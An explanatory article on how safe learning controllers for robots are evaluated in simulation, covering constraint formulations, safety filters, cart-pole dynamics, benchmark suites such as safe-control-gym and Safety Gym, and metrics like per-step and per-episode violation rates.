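# Evaluating safe learning controllers in simulated robotics benchmarks: cart-pole tasks, random-policy tests and over-tuned thresholds

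## What is a safe learning controller?

A controller is the part of a robot that turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to push a cart or how much thrust to give a rotor. In a learning controller, some of the rule for choosing commands comes from data instead of an engineer's equations. A safe learning controller must also keep the robot within stated limits, for instance on speed, tilt or distance from a person, often while it is still learning. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) explain that this is difficult because the designer can specify the task but nobody knows the robot's physics exactly, for example because a payload has an unknown mass or a sensor is noisy.

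A car driving towards a wall illustrates the basic terms. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the car's speed and its distance to the wall. The action is the command for one time step, such as a certain amount of braking. A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each state. It may be a formula, a neural network or a draw from a set of probabilities. An episode is one run, from a starting state until a fixed number of steps has passed or something such as a crash ends it early. The designer assigns each step a reward, a number that is higher when the task goes well, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over an episode. A constraint is a condition on states or actions that is separate from how well the task is done, such as keeping the distance to the wall above zero.

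### Hard constraints and cost budgets

One kind of constraint, called a hard constraint, must hold at every step of an episode. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) write it as c(x, u) ≤ 0, for state x and action u, in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated robots that includes the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart). A single step with c above zero violates the constraint, even if every later step satisfies it.

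Much of reinforcement learning uses a looser requirement. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost C as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a budget d:

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied this formulation to neural-network policies for simulated walking robots. The formulation is appealing partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same learning methods can handle both.

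Suppose a safety budget allows an average of 25 steps over the limit per episode, without discounting. A policy that stays within the limit in half of its episodes and exceeds it for 50 steps in each of the others meets this budget exactly. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to the formulation because it tolerates rare catastrophes as long as the average stays low. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of an episode containing any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, while a budget of 25 guarantees nothing about that share. A limit on the average is equivalent to a ban on all violations only when the budget is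 zero.

An intermediate option, which Brunke and colleagues call a probabilistic constraint, requires each step to satisfy the condition with probability at least p. Even a high p can allow violations in most episodes. If steps were independent, a p of 99.9% would leave only about 37% of 1,000-step episodes free of violations.

Budgets make sense when the limit applies to a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use has to stay below what its battery holds until it reaches a charger. A collision is a different kind of event, and it is odd to set a limit on the average number of collisions.

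### Safe, irrecoverable and unsafe states

A hard constraint divides states into those that satisfy it and those that break it. This is too coarse for control because some states satisfy the constraint but make breaking it unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 400/10, or 40 m. At 30 m from the wall, it has not crashed or broken any rule about distance, but it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Even under full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

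*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides states into three kinds. Unsafe states are those that people have declared off limits. Irrecoverable states are not themselves off limits, but every possible sequence of actions from them leads to an unsafe state. In a safe state, at least one action leads to another safe state, so a controller that keeps choosing such actions can stay safe indefinitely. Control theorists call a set of states with this last property control invariant.

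Whether a state is safe depends on all of its variables, including speed. At 30 m and 10 m/s, the same car is safe because it needs only 10 m to stop. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute this effect for a simulated vehicle on a race track in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The safe region shrinks further inward from the track's edge as the vehicle goes faster.

For a controller, the border that matters is between safe and irrecoverable states. A car can cross it without any visible sign. A crash detector detects only the border between irrecoverable and unsafe states, which the car reaches two seconds after the mistake. Finding the first border is the hard part of the subject. For the car, it takes one line of school physics. For a robot with a dozen joints, or one that its makers can only observe from outside, someone has to compute the border approximately or learn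 it from data.

### Three designs

The controllers that researchers put through simulated safety tests differ mainly in where the safety is supposed to come from.

In the first design, safety comes from training. The learner receives a reward and a safety cost, and looks for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping the cost within a limit. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method should not be confused with a hard safety filter. The method of Achiam and colleagues instead limits how far the policy may move in one update, and a theorem bounds how far the cost can overshoot. The bound is loose, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and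 an update limit of 0.01 (values chosen here for illustration), it allows an overshoot of about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost that one step of the new policy can make in any state. After training, nothing checks the policy's actions before they reach the motors, so safety depends on what the policy has learned.

The second design learns the robot's dynamics, which Brunke and colleagues write as a known part plus an unknown part learned from data. At each step, the controller uses the resulting model to search for a sequence of actions that does the task and satisfies the constraints over the next stretch of time. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the robot's new state. Engineers call this model predictive control. To allow for errors in the model, cautious versions tighten the constraints so that the planned path keeps some distance from the true limit.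 Oh and colleagues point out that the approach usually needs a rough model, an initial safe region and a backup controller in advance, and that its guarantees typically hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

The third design is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the nominal policy proposes and replaces or alters it if it looks dangerous. The nominal policy can come from any source and need not account for safety or even perform well. This separation makes filters attractive to engineers but awkward to evaluate, because the behaviour in a test depends on both the policy and the filter.

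The designs can be combined. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a safety cost during training and a hard filter when the robot runs, at least where a single violation would be catastrophic.

### The filter rule and projection

A filter needs a safety function Q(x, u), which gives a score to action u in state x. In the version that Wang and colleagues derive from reachability analysis, the theory of which states a system can be steered into or kept out of, the score has a concrete meaning: it is the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it takes u now and acts as safely as possible from then on. The basic rule, in the form that Sue and colleagues use, is short:

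- if Q(x, u) is above the threshold, apply the proposed action u;
- otherwise apply the action with the highest score in that state.

For the car, a usable score is the distance left after the next time step minus the stopping distance at the new speed. Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the nominal policy holds the speed at 20 m/s, from which the car needs 40 m to stop. At 45 m from the wall, the proposed action would leave the car 41 m away, so it scores 1 and passes a threshold of 0. One step later, the same action would leave 37 m and score −3, so the filter applies full braking instead. Full braking scores 1, and the car stops 1 m from the wall. With a threshold of 2, the filter would have started braking one step earlier.

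Sue and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays in one if the controller uses the exact safety function and a threshold of zero. The guarantee doesn't apply if the system starts in an irrecoverable state, where the highest-scoring action is only the least bad option. It also doesn't apply to a learned safety function, because the same network is used to evaluate the proposed action and choose the fallback, so one error can make both wrong.

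Some filters score in the opposite direction. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future failure. A high score therefore means danger, and the filter allows actions that score at or below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it more lenient. "Raising the threshold" can thus mean making a filter stricter or more lenient, depending on what the score measures. Their filter also has no single fallback action, and instead removes the rejected actions from the policy's options and samples from those that remain.

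Switching to the safest action is a blunt correction. A nominal policy that keeps heading for the border makes the filter switch on and off, and Wang and colleagues note that the motion can become jerky as a result. Projection is the gentler alternative. It looks for the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, usually the one that minimises the squared difference. What counts as permitted often comes from a control barrier function. This is a smooth function h of the state, zero or positive on a set of states that all respect the constraints and negative elsewhere, such that in every state of the set some available action satisfies

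dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set h may fall quickly. As it nears zero the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so the state can approach the border but not cross it.

For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, and the simplest choice of α is h per second. At 45 m and 20 m/s, h is 5 m, and the condition requires braking of at least 3.75 m/s². If the controller proposes holding the car's speed, a projection filter applies exactly that much braking. It would have begun to brake, very lightly, at 60 m. The switching filter with a threshold of 0 does nothing until 41 m and then brakes as hard as it can. Both filters keep the car from hitting the wall, but they would produce quite different results in any test that counts how often a filter intervenes.

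Projection requires a search, which a computer can solve in real time as a small problem when the action enters the equations of motion linearly. In other cases, the search can be much harder. *FAITH* (2026), a filter for robots with many joints, trains a second network to output an approximately projected action directly, so its safety condition holds only up to learning errors. The definition also doesn't include a method for finding h, and Wang and colleagues say that no universal formula exists.

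### Two errors of a learned safety function

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action, whatever the nominal policy proposes, and that leaves the proposed action unchanged if it is already safe. A learned safety function can fail by passing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes an experiment that shows both errors. A ball rolls through a simulated maze with one block in it, and the filter brakes the ball whenever it rejects a push. The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. One of their filters used a learned summary of the camera image that left out the block, so it gave both scenes of each pair practically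 the same score. In 484 pairs it blocked both pushes, including the harmless one, and in 116 it allowed both, including the one that ends in a collision. Such a filter makes one error per pair wherever the threshold is set, and the threshold only determines which error it makes.

In less extreme cases, a stricter threshold still lets through fewer dangerous actions at the expense of blocking more harmless ones. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold from held-out examples so that the filter would pass no more than a chosen share of dangerous actions. With that share set at 0.2%, a filter that could read the block's true position blocked 60% of the harmless actions. It blocked 26% when the share was 2%, and 5% when it was 20%. These figures come from one maze and one kind of classifier and would differ on another task, but the direction would be the same, because a stricter threshold rejects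 everything a looser one rejects, and more.

A better safety function can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. At the same 2% allowance, a summary trained to predict danger reduced the blocked share to 16%, compared with 30% for the summary that had lost information about the block. When the goal was reachable, the ball reached it in 72% of episodes with no filter and in 39% with the filter that lacked this information, which braked so often that most runs stalled. That filter did make collisions rare, but a filter that rejected every push and left the ball at rest would have none.

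## What do cart-pole and the other simulated tasks test?

The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole that swings on a hinge. A controller can push the cart left or right, but no motor drives the hinge, so it can move the pole only by moving the cart. Engineers and reinforcement learning researchers have used the system for demonstrations since the mid-1980s, according to Yuan and colleagues, and it appears in many studies of safe learning. It is simple enough that a person can work out by hand what a good controller has to do, which helps when a controller fails. Cart-pole tests vary between studies, which give the controller different goals, set different limits, and respond differently when it breaks one.

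### Four variables and one force

The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity θ̇. (One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration.) The action is a horizontal force F on the cart. Write m_c for the mass of the cart, m_p for the mass of the pole, M for the two together, l for half the pole's length and g for gravity. Without friction, the equations of motion that Yuan and colleagues use are then

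θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m_p l θ̇² sin θ) / M] / [l (4/3 − m_p cos² θ / M)]

ẍ = [F + m_p l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)] / M

In the equation for the pole, the term g sin θ represents gravity, which makes a leaning pole lean further. The term with F has the opposite sign, so pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans brings the pole back up. The same F appears in the equation for the cart, so the controller cannot correct the pole without moving the cart.

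For a 1 kg cart with a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 m, the pole's equation near the upright position is roughly θ̈ ≈ 15.8θ − 1.46F, with θ in radians. With no force on the cart (F = 0), the angular acceleration is proportional to the tilt, so the tilt grows exponentially. A pole at rest at 1° passes 12° after about 0.8 seconds, or 40 steps of 0.02 seconds. The upright position is unstable, meaning that the pole would stay there only if it started exactly upright and nothing disturbed it.

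To keep a leaning pole that starts at rest from falling, the force must exceed Mg tan θ. With a maximum force of 10 N, this is possible only up to about 43°. A pole at rest at 60° is therefore already irrecoverable in the sense of the previous section, even though it is within a 90° limit. Speed also matters, as it did for the car. At a tilt of 6°, a pole falling faster than about 90° per second will break a 12° limit even if the controller immediately applies the full 10 N.

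The cart also has to set off in the wrong direction. Near the upright position the two equations combine into

(4/3) l θ̈ ≈ gθ − ẍ

For the pole to hold a steady lean, θ̈ has to be zero, so the cart must accelerate at gθ towards the side of the lean. To move the cart right, the controller therefore has to get the pole leaning right. But pushing the cart right tips an upright pole to the left, so the controller has to push left first, let the pole tip to the right, and then push right to keep up with it. People do the same when they walk with a broom balanced on one palm.

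Control engineers call such systems non-minimum phase, and Yuan and colleagues list the cart-pole as one. The effect is a property of the physics and no clever controller can avoid it. Multiply the combined equation by e^(−zt), where z = √(3g/4l), and integrate over time for a cart that starts from rest with the pole upright and never drops it. The terms for the pole cancel, which leaves

∫₀^∞ x(t) e^(−zt) dt = 0

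where x is the distance from the starting point, positive to the right. The exponential is positive at all times, so a cart that spends any time to the right of its start must also spend some time to the left of it.

Suppose the cart stands still at the left end of its permitted range and the pole leans slightly left. Position and angle are both within their limits, but the cart can catch the pole only by moving left, out of that range. A filter that checks position and angle separately would wrongly treat this state as safe.

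### Balancing, swing-up and goal-reaching

In the balancing task, the pole starts upright or nearly upright, and the controller has to keep it there. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, start the pole at a 6° tilt. In swing-up, the pole starts hanging down, and the controller has to swing it up by moving the cart back and forth. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) use this version in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. In goal-reaching, the pole starts upright and the cart has to travel. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, require the controller to move the cart to a target position as fast as possible. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in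 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start the cart on the left side of a rail 10 units long and reward the controller for bringing the tip of the pole close to a point on the right.

These tasks differ in how the goal relates to the constraints. In balancing, keeping the pole up is both the goal and the constraint, so a controller that gets better at the task nearly always gets safer too.

In goal-reaching tasks, moving quickly conflicts with keeping the pole within its angle limit. While the pole holds a steady lean at angle θ, the cart can accelerate at only g tan θ. Li and colleagues' limit of 0.2 radians therefore restricts sustained acceleration to about 2 m/s², and exceeding it can get the cart to the goal sooner. Günster and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning method that doesn't account for constraints. It earned more reward than their own safe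 method, but it exceeded the limit on the pole's angle on its way to the goal.

Swing-up differs again, because doing nothing is safe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues limit the cart's position, its acceleration, and the pole's speed when it is close to upright. A stationary cart with its pole hanging still never violates these limits. In the balancing task, doing nothing lets the pole fall within a second or so. An episode without violations is therefore much stronger evidence in balancing than in swing-up, unless the swing-up controller also swung the pole up.

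### One name, several kinds of limit

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the balancing task to test a monitor that predicts violations while a learned controller is running. The study's rules compare with those of the other five studies as follows.

| Study and task | Limit on the pole's angle | Limit on the cart's position | Limit on velocity or acceleration | Does a violation end the episode? | Is the controller's model wrong on purpose? |
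|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, swing-up | None | Adjustable | Cart's acceleration; pole's angular velocity near upright | No, the suite records it | The controller has no model |
| Yuan and colleagues, balancing | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user | Yes for the angle, if the reward is survival time | Yes, parameters overestimated by 150% |
| Li and colleagues, goal-reaching | 0.2 rad (11.5°) | None | None | No | No model, but an adversary pushes the cart |
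| Zolfagharian and colleagues, balancing | 12° ends the episode but does not count as unsafe | 2.4 units from the centre | None | Yes | The controller has no model |
| Tian and colleagues, balancing | 6° as printed | 2.4 from the centre | None | Yes | Yes |
| Günster and colleagues, goal-reaching | 90° | Yes, on a rail of 10 units | None | The method does not assume that it does | The controller receives the dynamics |

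The same cart-pole state can count as safe in one study and as a violation in another. If the pole tips to 20° while the cart stays near the middle of the track, Li and colleagues count a violation and Tian and colleagues count a failed episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues would end the episode but record it as safe, because they assume that only leaving the track can do damage. Günster and colleagues would neither count a violation nor end the episode. If the cart instead drifts 3 units from the centre with its pole upright, Zolfagharian and colleagues count a violation, but Li and colleagues do not.

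Two of the papers print unclear angle limits. Tian and colleagues give theirs as ±12π/360 radians, which is 6°, the same tilt at which their episodes start. They may have meant 12°, the value in the version that Zolfagharian and colleagues use. Günster and colleagues give the limit as 90° in their main text and as π in an appendix, though the cost formula in that appendix takes effect at π/2 (90°). Anyone reproducing either result should check the code.

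Deliberately wrong models also differ widely in how wrong they are. Tian and colleagues test a controller that mixes the actions of a predictive controller with those of a learned policy and relies almost entirely on the predictive controller at the start of training. The predictive controller plans with a cart-pole model that has a 1.0 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole and a length l of 0.5 m. In the simulation that stands in for the real system, the cart weighs 0.8 kg, l is 0.6 m and the pole weighs 0.3 kg, three times its mass in the model.

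The differences in mass mostly cancel in the equations, though. The total mass is 1.1 kg in both cases, and the denominator in the pole's equation, l(4/3 − m_p/M) near upright, is 0.621 in the model and 0.636 in the simulation. The model therefore mispredicts the pole's angular acceleration by only about 2%, but it underestimates the cart's response to a push from the upright position by about 15%. The limited prediction error may be why the predictive controller on its own, with the faulty model and no learning, had no failures in the first 100 episodes in any of five runs. The mixed controller had none either, so this test cannot show that it is safer than the predictive controller alone. Reporting the prediction error as well as the altered masses would make it easier to judge how hard a mismatch is.

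Li and colleagues train a second network to cause violations by pushing the cart with up to half the force available to the controller. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and a method based on reachability analysis had both kept the pole within its limit without this adversary, but they did not do so reliably against it. Li and colleagues' full method and a simpler version of it stayed safe throughout. However, the adversary came from training their own method, and one trained against another controller might have found other weaknesses.

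### When a violation ends the episode

The traditional reward for balancing is 1 for every step in which the pole is upright, and the episode ends when the angle passes its limit. The total reward is therefore the number of steps the controller kept the pole upright. Even a learner with no safety cost and no filter has an incentive to keep the pole inside the limit, because it receives reward only while the pole stays there.

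This makes it hard to tell whether a controller is acting safely or just seeking reward. If a safe method keeps the pole up, an ordinary learner might have done the same, and balancing is easy enough that even some untrained networks can do it. An ordinary learner that drops the pole may just be a poor learner. Neither result shows whether the safety mechanism would work on a task where breaking the limit increases the reward.

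For this reason, Li and colleagues let episodes continue after violations during training. They argue that a safe method should learn how to stay safe from the values of the constraint function alone. To make the comparison fair, they gave the methods with no safety mechanism a bonus for every step without a violation. SAC with this bonus still broke the limits heavily, even with no adversary. This doesn't show that ending episodes at violations helped such learners in other studies, because Li and colleagues didn't train the same learner under both rules. Their task also rewards speed, and the conflict between that goal and the limit could explain the violations by itself.

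When rewards are negative, ending the episode creates the opposite problem. Tian and colleagues subtract 1,000θ² at each step, plus a term for a cart that strays from the centre. At the starting tilt of 6°, that is about 11 points per step. A learner could stop the losses by dropping the pole as quickly as possible, so violations need a penalty. Theirs is 10,000 points, about as much as a learner would lose in 900 steps at the starting tilt. They describe SAC as disregarding safety during training, but this reward gives it a very strong safety signal. On average, it failed in 93.6 of its first 100 training episodes. After training, its return on the cart-pole was comparable to that of their own method. The large difference in safety between the two methods therefore concerns the learning period, and it matters a great deal if learning takes place on a real machine but much less in simulation.

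Survival and safety are closely related under the traditional reward, but a controller can score well on survival and still be unsafe. The controller that Zolfagharian and colleagues trained kept the pole up for an average of 193 steps out of a possible 200. Yet of the 2,200 episodes they recorded from it to train their monitor, 215 ended with the cart off the track. When the reward is survival time, a late violation lowers it very little. If all the safe episodes had run to 200 steps, the average of 193 would mean that the unsafe ones lasted about 130 steps on average and still earned about two thirds of the full reward.

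The rule for when an episode ends also changes the violation rate, even for the same controller. Suppose a pole falls at step 40 of a 200-step episode and stays down. If the fall ends the episode, 1 of 40 steps is a violation, or 2.5%. If the episode continues, 161 of 200 steps are violations, or about 80%.

The safety function that a filter learns can depend on how it treats what happens after the first violation. One existing approach ignores everything after that point and assigns a state the value γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. Günster and colleagues instead add up all future violations, discounting later ones. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step in violation counts as 1, and the next violation is 50 steps away. Then γᴺ is 0.61 whatever happens afterwards, while the sum is about 3 if the robot recovers after five steps and about 60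 if it never does. A threshold that works for one of these functions would be meaningless for the other.

It still makes sense to end an episode after a failure, because a real robot usually can't carry on after a crash, and a simulation may run for hundreds of steps after the pole falls, teaching the learner little. The confusion is much smaller when the reward does not depend on survival. If the reward does depend on it, a study can at least train an ordinary learner under the same termination rule to show what the safety mechanism adds.

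### safe-control-gym

Yuan and colleagues built *safe-control-gym* because control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers were testing their methods on different software. Reinforcement learning programs mostly used OpenAI's Gym, an interface through which a learner sends an action and receives the next state and a reward. Control methods need more information. For example, a predictive controller must be given the equations of motion and the constraints in advance, in a form it can calculate with. The suite keeps the Gym interface and adds three things.

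The first addition is a symbolic model, which gives the equations in a form that software can differentiate automatically. The second is symbolic constraints. A user can set linear constraints, quadratic constraints or simple upper and lower bounds on the state, the action or both, and the simulator reports the value of each constraint after every step. A predictive controller can use the formulas to plan, while a reinforcement learner can ignore them and use only the reported values, so both face the same limits.

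The third is a set of repeatable disturbances. The suite can randomize the starting state and the robot's masses and lengths. It can add noise, a constant offset or a brief jolt to the action or the measured state. It can also push the robot from outside, as wind would.

Besides the cart-pole, the suite contains two simplified quadrotors, drones with four rotors. One moves only up and down, so its motion is just z̈ = T/m − g, where z is the height, T the total thrust and m the mass. It is linear and easy to analyse. The other moves in a vertical plane, with a separate thrust on each side:

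ẍ = sin θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m

z̈ = cos θ · (T₁ + T₂) / m − g

θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d / I

Here d is the lever arm of the thrusts and I is the drone's resistance to rotation. This drone must tilt to move sideways, and tilting reduces its lift, so limits on height and tilt interact. Each robot's task is either to hold a position or to follow a path such as a circle, a square or a figure of eight.

The team compared the share of time that four controllers spent in violation while they were learning to balance the cart-pole:

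- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method with no safety mechanism.
- PPO with a safety layer. A network learns a linear approximation of the constraints beforehand, and the layer uses it to correct unsafe actions by projection.
- A control barrier function whose model of the robot is wrong, with a network that learns to correct the resulting error in dh/dt.
- Predictive control with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns how the robot departs from the given equations and how uncertain its own predictions are. The controller tightens the constraints where the uncertainty is large.

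The barrier function and the Gaussian-process controller needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce their violations. After training, all three respected the constraints about equally well. Plain PPO also reduced its violations but did not match the barrier function or the Gaussian-process controller.

The speed of the two model-based methods is easy to overinterpret, because they started with equations of the right form, even though the team had overestimated the parameters by 150%, while the PPO controllers started from nothing. In a related comparison of task accuracy, the Gaussian-process controller performed as well before any training as the reinforcement learners did after around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the prior model. Plain PPO improved even though it is not designed to satisfy constraints, because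 a controller that holds the cart-pole steadier will break fewer of them anyway.

The two performed equally on the cart-pole, but an "impossible" task for the planar drone separates them better. The path it had to follow extended beyond the constraints, so no controller could follow it exactly without breaking them. The Gaussian-process controller met the constraints and gave up some accuracy, while a simpler predictive controller with the same kind of parameter error did worse on the constraints. PPO with a safety layer broke the constraints less than before but struggled to balance meeting them with following the path.

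Tests with disturbances gave no single ranking either. Controllers with a model handled changes in pole length better than those that had learned purely by trial and error, but they had no such advantage when noise was added to the action. A version of PPO that had trained against an adversary disturbing its actions withstood noise well but was less robust to a pole of the wrong length.

The suite's makers produced these results in 2021 as a demonstration, and noted that such comparisons depend on careful tuning. The results are best read as a historical example of what a shared test makes possible, and they don't settle which family of methods is safest.

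### The Real-World RL suite and its difficulty setting

The realworldrl-suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020) has a broader purpose. It takes simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite and adds the difficulties that make reinforcement learning hard to use outside a simulator, such as delays, noisy sensors and constraints. The robots range from the cart-pole, with five observed numbers and one action, through a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot to a humanoid with 67 observed numbers and 21 actions.

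Each robot has its own list of constraints. For the cart-pole there are three:

- the cart must stay between two points on the track;
- its acceleration must stay below a maximum;
- the pole's angular velocity must stay below a maximum whenever the pole is close to upright.

The condition on the pole allows fast swings lower down, which the controller needs to get the pole up. The walking robots have limits on joint angles, joint speeds and how far the body may lean. The four-legged robot and the humanoid also have limits on the force at their feet, and the humanoid has limits on impact force to its head or torso.

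A setting called safety_coeff controls how strict each limit is, from 0 (hardest) to 1 (easiest). A violation count from this suite means little without the setting, because the same policy on the same episodes will produce more violations as the coefficient falls. Each constraint has its own physical limit, so 0.5 on the cart-pole may not be as hard as 0.5 on the humanoid. A study that reports several settings is more convincing than one that reports only the setting at which its method did well.

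Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two strong learners of the time for 30,000 episodes with five seeds. In their experiment on constraints, the learner optimized only for the task, and the suite counted how often it broke the constraints. These counts give a baseline for safe methods to improve on, but they don't test any safety mechanism.

The violations were also unevenly spread over an episode. On the cart-pole, they were more frequent while the cart was swinging back and forth to raise the pole. A longer episode can therefore make the same behaviour look safer. If a policy breaks a limit in 50 steps during the swing and never again, its share of violating steps is 25% in a 200-step episode and 5% in a 1,000-step one.

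The suite can also delay actions or observations by a chosen number of steps. Both learners performed worse as these delays grew. Delays are relevant to safety filters too, since a filter that receives old measurements evaluates a state the robot has already left. An unstable pole's tilt may be recoverable when the sensor measures it but not when the correction arrives.

### Navigation and the tasks beyond it

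Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, tests navigation instead of balancing. A simple point-like robot, a small car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object across a floor that contains hazards. Contact with a hazard incurs a cost, and the policy usually has to keep within a cost budget. Layouts vary between episodes, so a policy can't just memorise a route. Yuan and colleagues point out that Safety Gym offers no symbolic equations or constraints, which makes it awkward for control methods that need them. Its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, keeps the navigation tasks and the separation of cost from reward, and adds more robots, speed limits for walking robots, and tasks with camera images or several robots at once. The rolling-ball task that Mootz and colleagues used in 2026, described in the previous section, resembles these navigation tasks on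 a smaller scale.

Navigation and cart-pole tasks test different skills, so a filter could do well at one and badly at the other. In navigation, the robot has to detect danger, often from limited sensor readings, but among fixed obstacles it can usually stay safe by stopping. A filter can therefore brake whenever safety is uncertain. A cart-pole has no position within its limits where it can simply stop, so a filter that intervenes must keep acting correctly, perhaps for many steps.

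When obstacles move, a robot can't stay safe simply by stopping. Günster and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to cross a room while another robot drove about and waved its arm. The wheeled robot could observe the hand's position but not the arm's joints, so it could not know exactly where the whole arm was. Reaching the goal safely required a detour, and the method of Günster and colleagues clearly beat the alternatives on both safety and performance. They suggest that methods with a Lagrange multiplier got stuck trying to balance the two.

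In another of their tasks, a robot arm with three joints plays air hockey and must not hit the table or exceed its joint limits. The best way to score respects these limits. Lagrange-multiplier methods were competitive, and the safer method learned more slowly and finished with a lower score because it hit the puck more cautiously near the edges. The contrast between goal-reaching and balancing on the cart-pole thus also appears with more complicated robots. The outcome can depend more on whether the best policy already respects the limits than on the number of joints.

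The experiments of Tian and colleagues show that cart-pole results may not hold for other systems. Besides the cart-pole, they simulated a chemical reactor and two versions of blood-sugar control, one with insulin alone and one with a second hormone. On the cart-pole, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues from the first section, failed in 21.8 of its first 100 episodes, averaged over five runs, against 93.6 for SAC. This advantage disappeared in the reactor, where CPO failed in all 100 episodes and SAC in 99.2, and in blood-sugar control with two hormones, where CPO failed in 72.4 and SAC in 59.4. SAC's two-hormone results varied so much between runs that its lead there may be chance.

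## How is safety measured, and how many episodes are enough?

Tian and colleagues counted failed episodes, while Yuan and colleagues measured the share of time that a controller spent in violation. A reader can't calculate one figure from the other without knowing how the violations were spread across episodes. To compare two safety results, a reader needs to know what each study measured, over how many episodes, and for how many separately trained controllers.

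### Violations, costs and safe episodes

Suppose a test consists of N episodes and episode i lasts Tᵢ steps. Let vᵢₜ be 1 if the robot breaks any constraint at step t of episode i, and 0 otherwise. "Violation rate" can then mean either of these:

violation rate per step = Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ

violation rate per episode = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Σₜ vᵢₜ > 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

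A robot that breaks a limit for exactly one step in every 500-step episode has a violation rate of 0.2% of steps and 100% of episodes. A robot that breaks the limit at every step of one episode in 500, and never otherwise, has the same per-step rate but a per-episode rate of only 0.2%. If a violation means hitting a person, the first robot is far worse, because it does so in every episode. The per-episode rate suits events like this, which are bad as soon as they happen. The per-step rate suits harm that builds up over time, such as a motor overheating, where one step over the limit may be harmless but a whole episode over it may burn out the motor.

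Neither rate measures how severe a violation is. The accumulated cost of an episode, Cᵢ = Σₜ cᵢₜ, can, if each step's cost grows with the size of the violation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of simulated tasks, some with costs that grow this way and some with fixed costs. A humanoid that has to stay below a height limit incurs a cost proportional to how far it rises above the limit, while a robot that exceeds a speed limit incurs the same cost however fast it goes.

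Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, propose a training method for tasks where no violation is acceptable, and report the share of episodes with no cost at all:

safety probability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ = 0]

If every violation has a positive cost, the safety probability is one minus the violation rate per episode. Average cost cannot replace it. On a task in which a simulated swimmer has to respect a speed limit, two existing methods, FOCOPS and P3O, both had a safety probability of 0.88, but their average costs were 3.0 and 0.22, respectively. The cost of FOCOPS varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

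The word "safe" also covers very different standards. For Wagner and colleagues, any cost makes an episode unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests finished controllers without access to their internals, counts a safety failure only when an episode's cost exceeds 100. Suppose a policy spends 20 steps of every episode in violation, at a cost of 1 per step. Its safety probability is zero by the first standard, yet it meets the budget of 25 and has no safety failures at the limit of 100.

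### Safety and task performance

Like the motionless cart in the swing-up task, a robot that does nothing can have a perfect violation rate. Wagner and colleagues therefore also report a safe reward, which counts the return Rᵢ (the total reward of episode i) only if the episode had no violation:

safe reward = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

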